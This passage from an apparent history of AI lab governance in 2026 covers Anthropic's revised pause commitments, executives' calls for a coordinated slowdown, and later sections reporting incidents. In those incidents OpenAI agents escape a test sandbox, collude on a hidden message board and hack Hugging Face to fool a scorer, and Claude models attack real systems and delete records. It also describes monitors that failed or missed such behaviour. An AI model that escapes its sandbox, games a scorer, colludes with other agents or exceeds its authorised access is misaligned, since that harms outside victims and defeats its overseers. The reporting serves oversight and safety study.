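- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

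A third promise is to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so would cost no more than it cost the competitor. Keeping this promise would not necessarily involve a delay.

Those situations do not include a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell whether any are. People worry about this case most, and Anthropic has made no firm promise to stop in it. The second situation also requires evidence about every relevant competitor, which would be hard to get without something like the independent reviews that few companies have accepted.

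The definition of "highly capable" is therefore important, and Anthropic has revised it twice. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and that this is likely to lead to further acceleration.

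Doubling the pace is a steep requirement. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples every year and better methods triple what developers can get out of it, for a ninefold gain in a year. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision also made clear that a steady or slowing overall pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, and that a steady trend might simply continue. But under this rule, AI could come to do a large share of the research without triggering the test for acceleration, which would leave only the replacement test.

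Anthropic narrowed the gap a little in April 2026 when it confirmed, in response to readers' questions, that it could still pause in other circumstances. The July text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the promises do not cover. SaferAI had criticised similar wording in other companies' frameworks a few months earlier.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

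PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* is fairly representative of the public reaction. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any laboratory worthless. He thought the Wall Street Journal's account, that Anthropic had weakened its promises under competitive pressure, was oversimplified but not wrong.

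In a narrow sense, Anthropic followed the rules. It had always described the policy as open to revision, and it published the new version with its reasons, as a company that changes its approach should do under the Seoul text. The earlier footnote about rivals also made the withdrawn promise less absolute than the headlines suggested.

The critics are right about the larger point, because a promise to stop is valuable mainly for binding a company when stopping would hurt its business. Anthropic removed its promise because it foresaw being in that position, so nobody can now rely on a similar promise from a company under similar pressure. The Seoul text also makes no exception for careless rivals. A company could get around this and still follow the letter of the commitments by basing its threshold on how much danger its model adds to what others have already created. But the threshold would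 then rise whenever someone else behaved badly.

Version 3.0 added duties that the old policy lacked. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must admit when it believes a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the report. For some future models, it must show outside reviewers a nearly complete copy of the report if the public version leaves out too much. These duties may help outsiders learn more about the danger, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop.

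The table sets the two companies' clauses side by side.

| Text | When the company would halt | What would end the halt | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its safety measures fall behind its models | The measures are in place | No excuse |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model in training matches one that still lacks the required security | Adequate security is in place | May lower its safeguards |
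| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and either a clear lead or uniformly careful rivals | Adequate safeguards, or the loss of its lead | No firm promise to halt |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model is still "critical" after safeguards | Better safeguards bring the score down | No stated exception |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model is Critical and no adequate standard for safeguards exists | OpenAI specifies the standard | May lower its safeguards but must stay stricter than the rival |

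### From promise to legal duty

While the companies were loosening these clauses, California, New York and the European Union were putting laws in place that built on the companies' frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In Europe, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

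California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only by their own staff. This closes part of the gap that the Seoul text left for internal use. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

The law gives a written promise to stop some force, but it also gives companies a reason to write weaker promises. A company that promises to "strongly consider" halting is much harder to fine than one that promises to halt at a fixed threshold and then carries on, because the latter has plainly broken its framework.

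New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. The fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so the publicity from a violation may deter companies more than the fine.

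Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This is the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

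## January to June 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI ask for a way to slow down

In January 2026, a month before Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone, Amodei publicly explained why he thought no company could slow down by itself. He was speaking at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, alongside Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Both men said they would rather have more time.

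### Davos and *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in a year or two, perhaps slightly longer. Hassabis stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, by the end of the decade. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he added that a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast might be good, to help society get the change right, but that this would require coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own.

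The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down. He said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said that would leave a competition between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work that out.

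He didn't explain how. Two American companies have the same temptation to race as two countries, and Anthropic and Google also had to worry about OpenAI. But American companies share a government, which could inspect them all and enforce an agreement.

In another session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He said he had always hoped that developers would work together scientifically as AGI came close.

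Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* that the executives knew they were in a prisoner's dilemma and wanted someone to get them out. He thought only governments working together could do that, but Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had just told the same meeting that the institutions for solving shared problems were under threat. The only slowdown in sight was an involuntary one, caused by shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory. Hassabis had discussed the shortages with a reporter before the meeting, and in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* he allowed that slower progress "may be a good thing".

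On 26 January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology was so valuable and an agreement would be so hard to enforce.

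He did see room for "a slight moderation". Democracies would deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, and could then use some of the extra lead to build AI more carefully. If the controls added two years to the lead, for example, companies could spend one of those years on safety and still be a year further ahead than before. The companies would also need a common legal framework, because otherwise one of them could use the extra time to get ahead of its domestic competitors.

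Amodei estimated in the same essay that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. Even so, he asked only for limited rules, because he thought stronger measures would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

### April: Anthropic keeps Mythos from general release

Some of that evidence came from computer security. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it would not release the model to the public. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for years. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that one flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

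Anthropic wanted to give the maintainers of such software time to fix it before attackers had a similar tool, so it offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work. It announced the programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) found the restriction reasonable in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

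About 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

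This kind of head start helps only if defenders can fix flaws before it ends. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Checking and fixing the flaws had already become slower than finding them. Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 organisations, but thought hundreds of thousands would eventually need the best available tools. It wanted to release models of this ability generally, but said that it did not have good enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did.

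Anthropic withheld Mythos without waiting for its rivals and gave up sales to do so. But this did not slow its research, because its own staff kept using the model.

The restriction also concentrated power. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that a private company could now break into almost every well-known software project. Anthropic's weights had also become a more attractive target for thieves. General release would have spread this power more evenly, but it would also have given criminals the model before most of the flaws had fixes.

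### 4 June: Anthropic's evidence that AI was speeding up AI

Two days after expanding the programme, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. They argued that AI was already accelerating its own development and that the world should have a way to slow it down.

Some of their evidence came from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At 50% reliability, the best Claude model could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The increase from 1.5 hours to 12 is three doublings in a year, or one every four months, compared with one every seven months in the earlier trend.

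Anthropic's internal figures were mostly new.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 | Treats trivial and important code alike |
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | Eight times as much in spring 2026 | Measures quantity, not quality |
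| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | A Claude model judged success |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small AI model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |

On the last of these, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Anthropic warned against reading any of the speed-ups as a gain in real training. It also said the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

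An eightfold increase in coding speed would make AI development less than eight times faster, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up 80% of the time needed to build a model, and AI makes it eight times faster while the other work takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 8, or 0.3 of what it was. Development is then about 3.3 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic was already running into it, because engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

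The question is therefore how much of the remaining work AI can take over. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents ran a safety research project from start to finish. They studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour.

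The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly using 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

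### From faster research to a possible pause

Favaro and Clark expected readers to object that the judgement humans still exercise matters most. They answered that great new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They also argued that even if people keep choosing the direction, each can direct far more work, and that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and then acquire.

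If models do acquire it, a model could design and train its successor without human involvement. The speed of progress would then depend mainly on computing power, and people would be left to check the results. Favaro and Clark worried that the rare misalignment in current models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models built their successors, until people lost control. They also thought that well-aligned models might find safety methods that people had missed, or be wise enough to stop. They were least certain about this part, and acknowledged that people might be unable to build tools to tell which was happening. That uncertainty is the best reason to want extra time, because people might not recognise the bad outcome until it was too late to respond.

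Favaro and Clark also considered two slower futures. In the first, progress would stall, perhaps because it needed a new idea or more energy and chips, but they thought this unlikely. In the second, AI would automate most development while people still set the direction, and they thought the evidence pointed to this one.

Anthropic did not ask for an immediate pause. It wanted governments and developers to have a way of slowing frontier development, or pausing it for a time, so that society and safety research could keep up. For such a pause to mean much, it set these conditions:

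- Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier would have to take part.
- They would have to be in more than one country.
- They would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

The participants would also need to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic did not propose answers. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as proof that rivals can verify restraint. But it said such systems had taken decades to build, and that there would not be that much time for AI.

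Anthropic wrote that if the means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other frontier developers verifiably did so too. In the table of two competing companies at the start of this history, this means accepting 6 units of profit when racing would bring 8. The commitment would be valuable if Anthropic kept it, but "expect" is weaker than "promise", and nobody could test it until verification was possible.

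The conditions are more consistent with Amodei's January essay than they appear. He had called slowing down untenable largely because nobody could enforce an agreement, and in June his company offered to help build a way to enforce one. But a pause across several countries would in practice need China to take part, and he still wanted to restrict China's access to chips. Export controls might encourage China to negotiate, or they might convince its leaders that a pause was meant to keep them behind.

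### OpenAI's international body and Amodei's law

On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They said an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and society's defences could keep pace.

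They did not say who would set up this organisation, which countries would belong to it, or who would decide when slowing was needed. They also did not name conditions under which OpenAI itself would slow down.

One of OpenAI's three main goals was to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers might do "a significant fraction" of its research. This was less ambitious than OpenAI's earlier target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by the same month, which Pachocki had presented, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

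There is a safety argument for building such a system. Altman and Pachocki believed that people would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. If they are right, stopping too early would leave safety researchers without the help they need. But the system could also speed up the work that makes models more dangerous. A slowdown would help most if developers could use the system for safety research while limiting its use for developing new capabilities. OpenAI's plan did not include such a limit.

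Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already warned about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, describing it as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information.

Amodei published his own policy proposals that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that Mythos had put the power and risks of AI beyond doubt, and that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was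 unacceptable.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, this would take the final decision away from the company. But it would do less about the danger described in *When AI builds itself*, because blocking a release does not stop a company from using the model internally. The government would at least get a warning from the test for automated research, if the test took place early enough.

Amodei did not ask for a general slowdown or a pause. He thought AI might soon need stricter controls, more like those for nuclear materials than those for aircraft, but he didn't want to write rules for that stage yet. He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He hoped the whole world would eventually join.

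| Source | What it asked for | When development would slow | What the company offered to do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | A worldwide option to slow or pause, with verification | When several frontier developers in several countries verifiably do so on the same terms | Research verification and organise talks |
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | An international organisation for coordinating AI efforts | "When needed" | No slowdown |
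| Amodei, June | Independent testing required by law, with government power to block releases | No general slowdown, but unsafe models would stay off the market | Publish a draft law and put substantial money behind it |

None of the three offered to slow development alone. Anthropic gave the clearest conditions for a joint slowdown, and OpenAI left the most undecided. Amodei's proposed law was the easiest to put into practice, because one country could pass it without China's agreement.

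### June's doubts and the companies' replies

Much of the press overstated Anthropic's request. Fortune reported in a headline that Anthropic was urging a global pause, and Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic favoured slowing down "unilaterally", which is almost the opposite of its position. Scientific American correctly reported that Anthropic wanted the option to slow down.

The timing also drew suspicion. Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing the week before, and had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers wondered whether the company was stirring up hype before selling shares. They had a point about the document's contents, because telling the public that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code is good advertising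 for a company that sells Claude to programmers.

On the other hand, telling prospective investors that a company might stop developing its main product could put them off. Hassabis, whose employer had been publicly traded for years, had also favoured a joint pause in January. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* interpreted the timing differently. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expected to go public within the year, after which shareholders might push them to put profit before safety. To Gizmodo, their appeals read like a warning that someone else needed to take control soon.

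The timing alone can't show a company's motive, so it is more useful to look at what the company has given up. Anthropic gave up very little with its June offer, since it would not have to slow down until a difficult verification system existed and its rivals had agreed. By contrast, it lost customers from the first day by withholding Mythos. The offer would become more convincing if Anthropic spent heavily on verification or accepted limits before everyone else did.

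Nolan doubted that the companies would agree on a pause, with stock offerings approaching at three of the main laboratories. She also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its own promise to stop. Dropping that promise is consistent with asking for a joint pause, but it made Anthropic's restraint depend on an agreement that did not exist. Anthropic responded to the missing details by promising to hold talks with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies in the following months, and to publish the results.

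Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, opposed slowing down but thought a company that wanted a slowdown could start by itself. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, he argued that if the laboratory with the best model wanted a slowdown, consistency required it to stop using that model for frontier research while giving everyone else access. He argued that the frontier would then not advance and no company would gain too much power. He complained that Anthropic did the reverse by using its best model for its own research.

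A single company could adopt his rule immediately. But the frontier could still advance, because rivals could use the shared model to build a better one, and nothing would then make them follow the rule too. Sharing a model like Mythos with everyone would also have given attackers the tool that Anthropic was trying to keep from them. A company could avoid that problem by adopting only the first half of the rule and keeping its best model out of its own research, but it would risk losing its lead.

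Some of the resistance was political. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it used talk of safety to win rules that would hold back competitors. Anthropic rejects the charge. Amodei wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real. He rejected the view, which he said was popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing".

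The administration publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admitted they could not leave the industry entirely alone. Fears about cyberattacks had already led them to improvise, starting in June with an export-control order that froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Amodei's proposed law would also have let the government keep a model off the market, but only for the four listed dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

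## July to early September 2026: a security incident, a staff statement and the first training pauses

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help make a slowdown possible. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported pausing some of their training.

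### What OpenAI's agents did

Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI traced the attack to an internal test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into a program in a prescribed way and retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

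OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had agreed to the investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

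The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also used login details they found exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that one victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. From 13 July the agents targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security team received the alert that exposed these intrusions on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said that the attack did not affect its customers' data.

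About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Delaying a release would therefore not have helped prevent the attack. The Seoul commitments' firm duty to assess a model before deployment would not have covered the research model.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI said at first that the models had been looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would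 check how they had obtained the flags.

According to the test's creators, 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the prescribed way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the attack. With no honest way to succeed, agents kept looking for ways to cheat, and some had enough computing budget to continue for days. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

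Some agents refused to join, writing that the attack was unethical. Others wrote that it was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly took part. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. During an earlier run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training had reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common, which OpenAI thought came from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

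The outside investigation did not cover the training. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to seven questions and gave the investigators six days on its premises. The company excluded questions about how well its safeguards had worked and how it had responded. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of these limits. The investigators took no payment and said they had noted any important redactions in their text.

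The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's report supports their finding about the scorer, though it drew partly on their work. The evidence is good enough to explain why these agents attacked, but not to show how common such behaviour is in OpenAI's models.

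### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the board, and resumed testing. The agents soon set up another board. The leaders handling the July outage did not know what the team had seen in May.

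In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. Another group of agents had taken over a German wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) noted that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

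On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives months before the attack (carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

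The emails support the argument that competition makes companies careless, since a release date apparently outweighed a safety concern. But OpenAI could have monitored its own tests without its rivals' agreement. It already monitored much of its training but had not extended the system to these evaluations. It later estimated that its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

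### Anthropic finds its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and on 9 September it added a fourth, from January. An outside contractor had built all four tests. The prompts described the test environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet.

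- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
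- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported a separate case. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Meta had an incident much like the one involving Opus 4.7. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta and Anthropic blamed the same contractor, Irregular, for leaving the internet connected. Irregular said it had fixed the problem.

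In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it saw was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been biased towards interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

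Anthropic's incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's in some respects. A single agent carried out each attack, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Still, closing the internet connection would not solve the whole problem. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

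### The staff statement of 28 July

The staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its one request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. It does not call for a pause or an immediate slowdown, so someone who thought the current speed was fine could sign it, as long as they wanted the ability to slow down later.

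The argument for the request is that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and nobody knows how much faster progress would then become. Capabilities might improve too quickly for people to understand or control the systems, so society may need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

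Anthropic had said much the same in June, but this time employees of competing companies said it together. The statement does not describe the tools, say who would decide to use them or set conditions for their use. It also does not mention the cyberattacks, although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the attacks had prompted the statement.

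Signatures accumulated quickly, so the published totals differ:

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous | A copy of the list saved by a GitHub user |
| 29 July | More than 1,200 | Fortune |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Simon Willison |

The first count comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), the second from *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the third from Willison (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI employees contributed 394 signatures. They credit their co-author Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing".

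The signatories included people who run frontier research. Amodei, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed. OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed by 2 August.

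Amodei was the only chief executive among the first twenty names on the statement's website. Altman, Hassabis and Musk were not among them, nor was anyone from xAI or a Chinese developer. A plan meant to cover the whole frontier would need xAI and the Chinese developers too.

The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow down the race, which goes well beyond the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. His suggestion was practical, since companies could work out how to verify a slowdown before anyone had agreed to one.

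OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies within hours, an easy step because it did not bind them to anything. Axios reported that OpenAI was then seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model. Anthropic took a stronger position on 31 August, when it said the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible, whereas the statement had only asked for help in developing one.

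In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models. Shared tests could provide one of the missing tools, since the companies' thresholds still differed. But because testing shows only what the tested model can do, it could not detect someone secretly training another.

The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement on 4 August. In Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, he cited the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and called for mandatory rules, which the statement had not requested.

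### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Both companies' pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If a model can get a high score by cheating, training may teach it to cheat.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Immediately after the attack, it had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then let these runs resume one by one under tighter controls. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

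OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing, moved safety research to the more secure systems first and announced no halt to pretraining. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and to Astra's possible Critical rating. OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

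The new safeguards included stronger isolation of risky work and much wider monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

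The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default. In June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff facing a top-priority alert need a good reason to continue. Staff still decide, though OpenAI hopes to eventually automate shutdowns for severe problems. The rule works only if the monitoring detects the serious problem.

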